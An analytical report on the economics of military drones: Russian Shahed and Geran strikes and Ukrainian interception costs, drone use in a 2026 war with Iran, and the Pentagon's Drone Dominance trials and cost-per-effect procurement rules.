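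Analysts disagree about which side now learns faster. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk think Ukraine can count on staying a step ahead because Russia is slow to adapt and reproduce innovations. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* argues that Russia's efforts to "learn how to learn better" have paid off and that Ukraine may have lost its lead in tactical adaptation. Fibre-optic drones support the second view, though they are only one case. The Russian system isn't especially orderly. The Moscow Times (2025) cites analysts who say the defence ministry still has no reliable central supply system, and volunteers raise money for drones and even tyres. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia runs competing design programmes in parallel factories for the Geran, its version of the Shahed.

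### What variety cost Ukraine

Ukraine's open system produced many more designs, which by 2025 had become what The Strategist called "a zoo of incompatible systems". Different drones may need different controllers and batteries, a pilot who changes units may have to learn a new machine, and a workshop has to stock parts for each model. These problems are probably serious, given how much hit rates depend on the pilot, but nobody has published an estimate of their size.

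Watling and Reynolds found that Ukrainian artillery fire was less accurate because the propellant charges came from many countries and differed in composition and quality. The army's fire control software could correct for common types but not for all the variation. Drones from hundreds of manufacturers, some of them not yet codified, are likely to vary at least as much.

The effect on unit cost is easier to estimate and looks modest. Suppose 50 companies made the 4.5 million FPV drones instead of 500, so that each built ten times as many. If each doubling of experience cut unit cost by 4 percent, as Lafond and colleagues found for wartime munitions, ten times as much experience (3.3 doublings) would make the drones about 13 percent cheaper, or $435 instead of $500. Ukraine would save nearly $300 million a year, but the saving would not be worth it if one of the 450 companies that closed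 would have developed the next way to counter jamming.

Ukraine's defence ministry can combine marketplace and central purchasing. It can let units try hundreds of products through the marketplace, use the results to set requirements for central purchases, and then order the best in bulk, much as Russia did with the Molniya. Central orders should make training and supply simpler, but they also give the manufacturer a reason to stop changing the design. The ministry would therefore have to keep buying from smaller producers if it wanted the next variant to arrive as quickly as the last.

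## Cost accounts of long-range drones and their interception

The best-known figures in the debate about cheap weapons are the $35,000 price of a Shahed and the $4 million price of a Patriot interceptor. If one Patriot stops one Shahed, the defender spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. This cost-exchange ratio includes only the prices of the two weapons, so it is a poor guide to whether the defender should fire.

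A defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine attacked the warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. According to Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, the strikes hit at least 20 sites and destroyed goods worth more than €2 billion, or roughly €100 million per site. A $4 million missile would have been well worth firing to save one of those warehouses, but it would be hard to justify against a drone heading towards a petrol station.

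Ukraine shoots down many drones with machine guns and cheap interceptor drones and jams the navigation of others, while some crash on their own. Because Ukraine doesn't fire Patriots at most drones, the $114 figure is close to the worst case.

The comparison also understates the defender's disadvantage, because it assumes that anyone with $4 million can buy another Patriot. Horowitz and Kahn note that Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of the interceptors in 2025. Almost nothing else in Ukraine's arsenal can stop a ballistic missile. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* reports only 26 interceptions from September to November 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* attributes a similar result in July to a lack of interceptors, when Ukraine downed 2 of 36 ballistic missiles in two large attacks.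 A defender who fires a Patriot at a drone may then lack one for the next ballistic missile and lose whatever that missile destroys.

### What each arrival costs Russia

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates what Russia pays for each target it strikes. The data, which Petro Ivaniuk compiled from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts, cover 28 September 2022 to 28 December 2024. In that time Russia launched more than 19,000 missiles and drones, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the Shahed-type drones failed to reach their targets, mostly because Ukraine intercepted them. The study counts the other 10 percent as having struck a target, whatever they hit.

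Missiles got through far more often than drones, with 89.9 percent of Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 94.6 percent of Kh-22 cruise missiles arriving. But a $35,000 Shahed drone with a 10 percent arrival rate costs $350,000 per arrival, while the Kh-22, apparently Russia's most cost-effective missile, costs about $1 million. The Kh-22 is cheaper per pound of explosive delivered, at about $450 a pound for 2,200 pounds, compared with about $3,200 a pound for the Shahed's 110 pounds.

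The study gives no cost-exchange ratio because the data do not show what Ukraine used to stop each drone. The $35,000 figure is also little more than a guess, halfway between the lowest estimate and the $50,000 that journalists often cite. The data also do not separate armed drones from the decoys that Russia launches with them.

Decoys make a large difference to estimates of the hit rate and the cost per hit. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The hit rate was 17 percent of all launches but 28 percent of strike drones. If every drone launched, including decoys, cost $35,000, each hit cost about $206,000. If the decoys cost $10,000 each (an invented figure), the cost per hit falls to about $147,000.

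A smaller correction goes the other way, because a drone that gets past the defences can still miss. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that publishes Welsch's monitor, counted 722 drones that got past in April 2026 and 595 targets that were hit. Russia's cost per hit would therefore be about a fifth higher than its cost per arrival.

Newer arrival rates change the result much more than either correction. Re: Russia (2025) reports that Ukraine stopped 94 to 97 percent of Shaheds between August 2024 and February 2025, but only 82 percent in May. The monitor's later issues give 91.5 percent for May 2026 and 86.8 percent for July. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a rate of 89 percent for propeller-driven Shaheds in October, and h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28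 листопада* (2026) gives 91 percent for 22–28 November.

| Period | Drones counted | Share that got through | Cost per arrival at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to December 2024 | All Shahed types | 10% | $350,000 |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | All Shahed types | 3–6% | $580,000 to $1.2 million |
| May 2025 | All Shahed types | 18% | $194,000 |
| December 2025 | All, with decoys | 17% | $206,000 |
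| May 2026 | All long-range drones | 8.5% | $412,000 |
| July 2026 | All long-range drones | 13.2% | $265,000 |
| October 2026 | Propeller-driven Shaheds | 11% | $318,000 |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Propeller-driven, with decoys | 9% | $389,000 |

Nearly all of these rates are based on reports from Ukraine's armed forces, which are a party to the war and can't always know what became of a drone that vanished from their radar. The first two rows are hard to reconcile, because more than half of the launches in the CSIS study took place in its last four months, when at most 6 percent of drones got through according to the other count. The two counts probably treat vanished drones differently.

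Even so, differences in counting alone cannot explain such large swings. With the assumed price unchanged, the cost per arrival fell by at least two-thirds in early 2025, then doubled over the following year. A single average, such as the $350,000, hides these repeated shifts in advantage between the two sides. By late 2026 an ordinary Shahed cost Russia about as much per arrival as it had in the study.

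Russia benefits even from some drones that never arrive. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* argues that single hits matter less than the combined strain on air defences and civilians. A drone that draws fire away from a missile helps Russia, but cost per arrival does not count this benefit.

### How the Shahed changed under fire

The Shahed-136 that Russia first received from Iran was simple. According to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, it had a 50-horsepower piston engine, flew at about 180 km/h and used largely commercial parts. A Ukrainian air force officer told C-UAS Hub that the first one over Kyiv, in September 2022, was a primitive machine that flew to fixed coordinates with a 40 kg warhead. He said Russia now has 14 types of warhead for its strike drones.

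Some of the early changes were cheap, such as black paint to make the drones harder to see at night and wing materials that scatter radar waves. Russia also made their satellite navigation more resistant to jamming and varied their routes and altitudes. By October 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, some Shaheds carried cameras and radio control so operators could chase moving targets near the front. A camera can also show designers how a flight ended. Russian developers were adding radio detectors to defend against Ukrainian interceptor drones.

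Replacing the propeller with a jet engine was a much bigger change. Russia received its first jet version, the Geran-3, in early 2025. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes it as an ordinary Shahed with a small Chinese jet engine, which roughly doubled the speed to 300–350 km/h but reduced the range and the size of the warhead. The Geran-4 is about three times as fast as the propeller version and can fly much higher. Welsch adds that it has terminal guidance. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone* reports a Ukrainian assessment that Russia introduced it to get past interceptor drones, finished preparing for mass production by January 2026 and began using it in combat in May.

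Launches of jet drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Ukraine brought down 2,688 in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The armed forces put that month's interception rate for jets at 66 percent, which implies about 4,000 launches.

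Russia took well over a year to get from its first jet drone to mass use, even though the weapon was fairly cheap and Russia was at war, with targets to fire at every night. Paint, antennas and warheads changed faster. Production seems to have been the slow part, as with fibre-optic drones, since Russia still depended on expensive engines from China.

### Whether the drone stayed cheap

The Shahed appears at first to have become much cheaper. Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* cites leaked documents in which Iran's price per drone was over $370,000, falling to $290,000 in an order of 2,000 and about $193,000 in an order of 6,000. Babaiev's *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly* reports that Ukrainian intelligence told CNN the cost had fallen to about $70,000 by 2025.

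But the earlier figures are the prices Iran charged, and the later one is Russia's own production cost. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Russia had expected to build the drone for $48,000, a quarter of the purchase price, but that upgrades had raised the cost to about $80,000 by April 2024. According to Espreso, from autumn 2024 Russia offset the cost of more expensive navigation equipment by fitting engines without a starter.

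The jet engine made the drone even more expensive. Quwa's *Russia's Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory* puts the price of the Geran-4 at a little over $100,000, about twice that of the propeller version. Mass production is unlikely to offset this increase soon. If each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 4 percent, the rate Lafond and colleagues found for wartime munitions, it would take 17 doublings to bring the price back down. Even at Wright's 20 percent, it would take three.

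The extra speed had drawbacks besides higher cost. UNN's *Jet-powered "Geran-4" proved to be more expensive and has a shorter range* gives a range of only 450 km, against up to 2,000 km for the original, and says the stronger fuselage is harder to mass-produce. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* attributes a fall in total launches that summer to the jets' cost and complexity.

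These changes partly support the sceptics' prediction that a drone able to meet a cruise missile's requirements would become a cruise missile. Meduza says the new models could more accurately be called small cruise missiles, and the newest, the Geran-5, looks like one, though it still costs a small fraction of what a Tomahawk does. Iteration kept the Shahed cheap while small changes were enough, but no longer did so once the drone had to fly faster to survive.

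The more expensive drone was nevertheless better value at first. The table uses Quwa's prices for both types. The September rate of 55 percent comes from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Jets stopped | Cost per jet arrival ($100,000 each) | Propeller drones stopped | Cost per propeller arrival ($50,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | 55% | $220,000 | – | – |
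| October | 66% | $290,000 | 89% | $450,000 |
| 22–28 November | 77% | $440,000 | 91% | $560,000 |

The cost per jet drone that gets through doubled within about two months because Ukraine got better at shooting the jets down. A jet drone that costs twice as much as a slow one has to get through twice as often to be worth buying. If 9 percent of slow drones get through, 18 percent of jets must do so, and the jets lose their advantage once Ukraine stops more than 82 percent of them. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports that Ukraine reached 84 percent on one day, but that was a record and not yet the normal rate.

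The jet drone's price is the least reliable number in this calculation. Quwa does not say who made the estimate, and CSIS mentions reports that Russia was interested in buying Iran's own jet model for $900,000 to $1.4 million. If that price was four times the production cost, as with the ordinary Shahed, the jet would cost at least $225,000 to make. At that minimum, the cost per jet drone that arrived in October would have been about $660,000, and the slow drone would have been better value throughout.

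Russia seems to want more jet drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who was asking allies for air defences at the time, said that Russian internal documents showed a plan to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. At $100,000 each, that would pay for at most 10,000 a month, more than three times the output that Ukrainian intelligence estimated in August.

### The war with Iran

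The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, provides a second set of figures, mostly from its first two weeks. Axios reported that Iran fired nearly 2,000 drones in the first week at American bases and allied targets in 12 countries. The United Arab Emirates announced on 2 March that Iran had fired 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles at it.

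Defenders shot down most of the drones. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) puts interception rates near 100 percent but gives no count. One drone that got through killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March. Others destroyed American radars and hit refineries, airports, hotels and ships. *Drones Like Bicycles* also reports that the drones brought air and sea traffic in the region to a halt, and comparisons of weapon prices do not include that loss.

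The table uses the Emirates' count of 689 drones to estimate how the defender's costs depend on the choice of interceptor. It assumes that the defender fires one interceptor at each drone and that every interceptor works. At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost Iran $24 million.

| Interceptor | Unit cost | Cost of 689 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $2.8 billion |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $86 million |
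| Merops interceptor drone | $14,000 | $9.6 million |

The Patriots were expensive and impossible to replace quickly, since 689 is more than Lockheed made in all of 2025. Firing just one at each of the 174 ballistic missiles would have used more than a quarter of a year's output in three days, in one country. Zelenskyy said on 5 March that the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. He had an interest in drawing attention to the shortage, but it was serious enough for the United States to rush 10,000 Merops drones to the region. The drones cost about $140 million in total, as much as 35 Patriots.

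Axios calls the Merops cheaper than the drone it is designed to kill. This claim depends on the usual price estimate for a Shahed, which Phenomenal World disputes. The essay points out that the American copy costs $35,000, although labour and materials cost far more in the United States than in Iran. A contact in Tehran gave a figure of about $4,000. The essay also reaches an estimate of $7,000 by dividing the price of the American copy by five, because a tractor made in the United States costs about five times as much to make as a similar one made in Iran.

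Neither estimate is strong. The contact's figure is unverified, tractors contain no navigation equipment, and the collapse of Iran's currency makes Iranian goods look cheap in dollars. But the objection is sound, because most published prices come from studies of Russian drones. If the true figure is $7,000, a $14,000 Merops interceptor costs twice as much as its target, and the 689 drones that attacked the Emirates cost Iran less than $5 million.

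By mid-March the Pentagon, which speaks for one side in the war, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen 95 percent from their peak. Launches can fall because bombers have destroyed the launchers or because Iran is saving its drones, so the drop doesn't show that interception worked. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the poor exchange ratio made attacking launch sites such a high priority.

Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggests this was partly because the war with Iran had depleted American stocks.

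### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Ukraine responded mainly by building interceptors that cost less than their targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) quotes an adviser to the defence minister who put the average price at up to $3,000. C4ISRNET (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 and a success rate above 60 percent. Zelenskyy had claimed a rate of 68 percent in October 2025. According to Meduza, the drones use machine vision for terminal guidance, so operators need less skill.

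The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that more than 20 companies work on interceptors and that the country made 100,000 in a year. By February 2026, interceptors accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine brought down, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, and for 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. The prices and success rates come from Ukrainian officials, who hope to export interceptors and so have a reason to understate the prices and overstate the success rates.

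Below is the cost of stopping one $35,000 Shahed with each type of interceptor. The calculation uses a 60 percent success rate for interceptor drones, including the Merops, and a 100 percent rate for missiles and the Coyote, which understates the cost of using the expensive weapons.

| Interceptor | Unit cost | Cost per drone stopped | Defender's spending per dollar of drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | $5,000–8,300 | $0.14–0.24 |
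| Merops | $14,000 | $23,000 | $0.67 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $125,000 | $3.60 |
| NASAMS missile | Just over $1 million | $1 million | $29 |
| Patriot | $4 million | $4 million | $114 |

These costs leave out the radars, acoustic sensors and crews that find the drones. Ukraine has to keep that network running at all times, so the true cost per interception is higher, especially on nights when few drones arrive.

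Guns and jamming can be cheaper still. CSIS lists heavy machine guns and false satellite signals, which steer drones off course, among Ukraine's low-cost defences. But a gun protects only the ground around it, and false signals work less well against a drone with a camera or a better antenna. CSIS also recommends testing lasers, such as Britain's DragonFire. Each shot uses little more than electricity, so most of the cost is the laser itself, and a country as large as Ukraine would need a great many.

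Russia's jet-powered drones countered this cheap layer of defence. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Euromaidan Press) explains that Ukraine's expensive missiles, which already shot down cruise missiles, could cope with a fast drone, but interceptor drones struggled to catch one. Mobile gun crews also lost most of their value. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of downing one jet-powered drone at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on what the defender has to use.

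Russia first used jet Shaheds in June 2025, but Harasym and colleagues say that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate their mass use. Once Ukraine began to respond, it moved quickly. A manufacturer unveiled a faster version of its interceptor in July 2026, and in August the army approved a jet interceptor that can land and fly again if it finds no target. By the end of August, four candidate interceptors had completed field tests against jet Shaheds.

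The defenders also had plenty of data. If a new method raised the interception rate from 55 to 77 percent, Ukraine would need about 70 attempts with each method to be fairly sure the difference was real. In late November, Russia was sending about 160 jets a day. The raids in effect gave the defenders free test targets, as the V-1 attacks had.

### Which side now pays more

Suppose Russia launches 100 propeller-driven Shaheds for $3.5 million, and Ukraine stops 90 of them with interceptor drones at $8,300 per successful interception, or about $750,000 in total. Ukraine's costs are lower than Russia's only if the ten drones that get through do less than $275,000 of damage each on average. A drone that lands in a field does almost none, and one that sets fire to a warehouse might do a hundred times as much or more. The total therefore usually depends mostly on damage, and nobody has published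 a reliable average for it.

Even occasional use of missiles would also change the result greatly. If Ukraine had to stop just three of the 90 drones with $1 million missiles, it would spend about $3.7 million in total, more than Russia spent on the drones, before counting any damage. To keep the ratio in its favour, a defender needs enough cheap interceptors in the right places almost every night.

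Ukraine can spend more to stop each jet. A hundred jets cost Russia about $10 million, so if Ukraine stops 77, it can spend up to $130,000 on each successful interception before the defense costs more than the drones. An interceptor could cost several times as much as current ones and still be far cheaper than its target. But 23 jets get through instead of ten, and their cameras and terminal guidance should help them hit something valuable.

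Cheap interceptors have clearly shifted the cost of interception in the defender's favour against slow drones. They are probably doing the same against jet-powered drones, though this depends on how many of those must still be shot down with missiles. But Ukraine's total losses very likely still exceed what Russia spends on the drones, as the Allies' losses to the V-1 exceeded what Germany spent on it.

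Both sides' advances in late 2026 cost more than the weapons that came before them. Russia accepted a higher price for jet drones that could get through Ukraine's defences, and Ukraine needs a faster, more expensive interceptor to stop them. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in September that engineers could design an interceptor to match the jets but that making it cheaply in large numbers was much harder, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*. With a 60 percent success rate, stopping 160 jets a day would take about 270 interceptors a day, or 8,000 a month. Ukraine found four promising designs in a summer, but it can't use them on that scale until factories can make enough of them.

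## Organised trials in the United States

In Ukraine, low prices coincided with urgency and loose rules, and both armies keep their results secret. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is closer to an experiment, because its organisers set the tasks, fix the prices and count the flights. Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, describes the original plan for four rounds of trials, called Gauntlets, over two years. In the first, 12 companies would share orders for 30,000 small one-way attack drones at $5,000 each. By the fourth, the price would fall to $2,300, and five companies would share orders for 150,000.

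The Pentagon also uses the trials to buy weapons. According to S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program*, the official invitation to the second round, the Pentagon announces quantities and prices in advance and buys from the companies whose drones do best. Each company knows what winning is worth and pays for its own development, as in Ukraine. The rounds are about six months apart, and companies that miss one can apply for the next.

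The Pentagon's trials lack a comparison group, such as makers of expensive weapons working to the same timetable and rules. The trials can therefore show how quickly cheap drones improve when an army tests them regularly, but not how much of the improvement comes from their low price.

### The first two rounds

Round 1 began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with 26 companies. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that about 100 troops flew the drones after only two hours of training. Each team used up ten drones, looking first for a stationary target up to 10 km away and then for targets in an urban area. Evaluators recorded accuracy and how long operators took to set up and find the target, and the operators judged whether they would take the drone into battle. The final score also included each company's ability to manufacture.

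A fibre-optic drone from Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points. Neros, a Californian company founded by drone racers, came second with 87.5. The other nine winners scored between 70 and 80.3.

Round 2 was harder to enter. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports that 49 companies took 79 systems to a qualifying trial in Michigan in June, each company bringing 20 drones. Companies that passed had to build another 120, which the Pentagon would buy, and deliver them at least two weeks before the final. A company that missed the deadline lost its place and its payment.

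Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies. Eleven platforms competed at long-range strike and twelve at close-quarters fighting, with five winners in each category. Perennial Autonomy, which also makes the Merops interceptor, came first in long-range strike, and Neros came first in close-quarters fighting.

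| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Entrants in the final | 26 companies | 19 companies, 23 platforms |
| Operators' training | Two hours | About three days (planned) |
| Distance to long-range targets | Up to 10 km | 5 to 20 km (planned) |
| Jamming | None | Planned |
| Price per drone | Up to $5,000 | $4,500 long-range, $3,500 close-quarters, munitions extra |
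| Winners | 11 companies | 9 companies, with Neros placing in both categories |
| Announced purchases | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

The drones' low price made a trial of this size affordable. If each of the 23 platforms came with 120 drones at the posted prices, the drones cost about $11 million in total, less than 4 percent of the $300 million or more that the Pentagon budgeted for the round. The same number of $2 million missiles would have cost about $5.5 billion.

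The test cycle is harder to shorten. Owen West and Travis Metz, who led the programme, told the Senate that winning companies would "iterate in weekly or monthly cycles, not years". In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), they expected companies to do this by working with frontline testing units. But the trials take place only twice a year. Companies had about two months between the qualifying trial and the final to apply what they had learned, and they also had to build 120 drones in that time.

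The companies may also have learned less from the results than they could have. The Pentagon publishes the rankings but withholds its scoring method and calculations, and it told companies not to expect to talk to operators during the final's scenarios. A company that finishes eighth could therefore know less about its failures than a Ukrainian manufacturer that has a 15-second video from a platoon commander.

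Officials want to speed this up in later rounds. In round 3, they plan to provide a longer-lasting test site with satellite jamming and other defences that companies can't easily reproduce, so that companies can change their drones in weeks. Round 4 is meant to favour companies that keep improving a drone while making it in volume. According to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, applications for round 3 closed on 13 October 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, expects round 3 to begin in spring 2027 and the whole competition to end in the autumn.

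### Whether the drones improved

After round 2, officials announced that all 11 platforms tested at long distance had reached 15 km. In round 1, six months earlier, only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 km. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the round 2 figure counts platforms rather than individual drones.

All 11 platforms could have succeeded at least once even if most of the drones failed. If each drone still had only a 24 percent chance of flying the required distance, a platform that made 20 attempts would have a 99.6 percent chance (1 − 0.76^20) of at least one success. The chance that all 11 platforms succeeded at least once would be about 96 percent. The drones probably did improve somewhat, since 15 km is harder to reach than 10 km, but the two figures do not show by how much.

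Officials also did not say whether the 24 percent is a share of all the drones or only of those sent to 10 km. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-range task in round 1 as four drones finding targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 km. If officials counted all four drones, at most 25 percent could have reached 10 km, and 24 percent would be nearly perfect. They probably counted only the drones sent to 10 km, because they presented the figure as a poor result.

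The entrants differed as well. The qualifying trial for round 2 had already removed any long-range drone that could not fly 10 km. In round 2, companies could enter a drone designed for distance, whereas in round 1 the same drone had to fly far and fight in a town. Longer training should have helped too. Other changes made round 2 harder, including the planned jamming and the thin air at Fort Carson, about 1,800 metres above sea level.

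The rankings changed a lot between the rounds. Of the nine companies that won in round 2, only Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI had also won in round 1. Auterion, Griffon and Ascent won in round 1 and flew again in round 2 without placing. Newcomers may have overtaken them, or the new tasks may have suited other designs. Chance probably played a part too, since ten drones per team is far too few to separate companies whose scores differ by two or three points.

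Skycutter fell from first place to fourth in long-range strike and did not place in close-quarters fighting. The rules may explain some of this, because fibre-optic drones had to fly the qualifying trial both with and without the cable. Jamming should have helped Skycutter, but the programme cannot jam freely. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, Leo Burkardt, an army officer who represents the programme on testing, acknowledged that American ranges need time to get permission for jamming from aviation and radio regulators. If the trials contain less jamming than a war would, they will underrate the drones that resist it best, and flying more sorties will not correct this.

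The organisers could measure progress more directly by keeping some of each round's winning drones and flying them again beside the new ones. A hundred drones from round 1 would have cost at most $500,000. With the same pilots, targets and jamming, any difference in the hit rate would come from the drones.

### What the Pentagon pays

Neros said that its round 2 order, for 14,000 drones, was worth more than $100 million, or just over $7,000 each. That figure almost certainly includes munitions, which the Pentagon prices separately at $3,250, so it does not show that the drones themselves became more expensive.

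Neros placed first in close-quarters fighting, with a posted order of 8,000 drones at $3,500 each, and third in long-range strike, with a posted order of 6,000 at $4,500 each. Together the drones cost $55 million, or about $3,900 each. Munitions, which the rules allow but do not require, would add $45.5 million if every drone had one, bringing the total to $100.5 million, or about $7,180 per armed drone. The price of the drone alone fell by 10 percent for long-range models and 30 percent for close-quarters ones, and a munition now costs nearly as much as the drone.

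These price cuts are weak evidence of learning, because the Pentagon set them. A company may accept a loss to win larger orders later, or may have been making a large profit before the cut. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Skycutter's winning drone costs about $1,500 to produce, less than a third of the maximum price in round 1.

The original plan was ambitious if the savings had to come from experience alone. Going from 30,000 drones to the planned total of about 340,000 is 3.5 doublings. If the price fell by Wright's 20 percent with each doubling, a $5,000 drone would end up costing about $2,290, almost exactly the planned price. If it fell by the 4 percent that Lafond and colleagues found for wartime munitions, the drone would cost about $4,330. The plan had also shrunk by February 2026, when West and Metz were promising more than 200,000 drones for $1.1 billion, or up to $5,500 each,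 compared with about $2,900 under the December plan.

The programme was also due to begin testing reusable bomber drones in October. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* gives a budget of $32 million for 1,200 of them. That is about $27,000 each, nearly three times Vernon's figure for a bomber drone in Ukraine.

### Slow deliveries

The Pentagon found designs it wanted in about two weeks of flying, but companies took much longer to make them. It accepted the first batch from round 1 in June and had shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services by then (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). Companies were supposed to deliver half their orders within two and a half months and the rest about two months later.

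By 25 August, more than five months after the Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 trial, the winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 percent. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, took these numbers from the programme's order tracker. The tracker's total is well below the 30,000 that officials usually give for round 1. Ukraine makes 13,440 FPV drones in little more than a day.

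Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything. Neros finished in early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones also finished, but all the drones from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI were still awaiting inspection. Troops could therefore use fewer than 13,440 drones.

Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of permitted parts. American law bars many Chinese components from military drones, and manufacturers elsewhere do not yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation equipment. The Pentagon expected this, and West and Metz had warned the Senate that the orders might strain suppliers. Part of the programme's purpose is to create enough demand for American and allied companies to build new factories.

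The shortage also affects prices. At an industry meeting in May, the programme acknowledged that a spool of fibre-optic cable costs $100 from one country and $1,000 from another. The more expensive spool would account for more than a fifth of the price of a long-range drone. Round 2 tightened the rules further by requiring batteries and motors from permitted countries, so companies had to change suppliers while trying to improve their designs and cut costs.

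Round 2 will be a harder test of production, because its winners must make twice as many drones as the Pentagon announced for round 1. They must deliver half within two and a half months of the order and the rest within five, and the Pentagon pays 20 percent less for late drones. For orders placed in late September, the first half would be due in mid-December and the second in late February, shortly before round 3. If deliveries slip by as much as they did in round 1, companies will still be making round 2 drones when operators are choosing the drones to replace them.

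### The contrast with Replicator

Deliveries were much worse under an earlier programme, Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, at a cost of about $1 billion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the idea as combining the large numbers of cheap drones seen in Ukraine with more autonomy, so that an enemy would have to use up weapons on them or let them through. By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems.

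Replicator's managers picked systems, many of them existing products, largely out of public view and released few prices or quantities. Drone Dominance publishes both before each round, which lets a small company judge whether to invest and lets outsiders see who has delivered late. This openness probably helped, but Replicator also had a harder task because it included larger, longer-range drones and uncrewed boats, which cost far more than an FPV drone and take longer to build. Much of the difference in numbers would have remained even if Replicator had held public trials.

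### Buying by cost per effect

In July 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, opened a contest for longer-range, ground-launched strike weapons. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon eyes November to demo ground launched precision strike weapons* (2026) puts the budget at $250 million. On the official contest page, *Ground-Based Affordable Mass Prize Challenge*, DIU asked for a unit cost below $250,000 at scale, a cost per effect below $500,000, a payload of at least 35 pounds and, preferably, a range of 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 km).

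A second round opened in November with up to $500 million. According to Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones*, DIU will rank the entries by this formula:

cost per effect = (unit cost + a share of the launcher, ground station and software) ÷ mission success rate

| Class | Range | Unit cost limit | Limit on cost per effect | Success rate needed at the unit cost limit |
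|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range | 20 to 600 nautical miles | $130,000 | $300,000 | 43% |
| Long-range | At least 600 nautical miles | $250,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

The last column leaves out the launcher and other shared equipment, so the real requirement is a little higher. A cheaper drone can fail more often. A long-range drone costing $50,000 would stay within the limit with a success rate of only 10 percent.

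A drone that stays within the limit can still lose, even if it is the cheapest. Suppose one drone costs $60,000 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while another costs $150,000 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The cheaper drone costs $300,000 per success and the more expensive one $250,000. If each launch also uses $20,000 worth of shared equipment, the figures rise to $400,000 and about $283,000. The gap widens because the cheaper drone needs five launches per success on average, and the more expensive one needs fewer than two.

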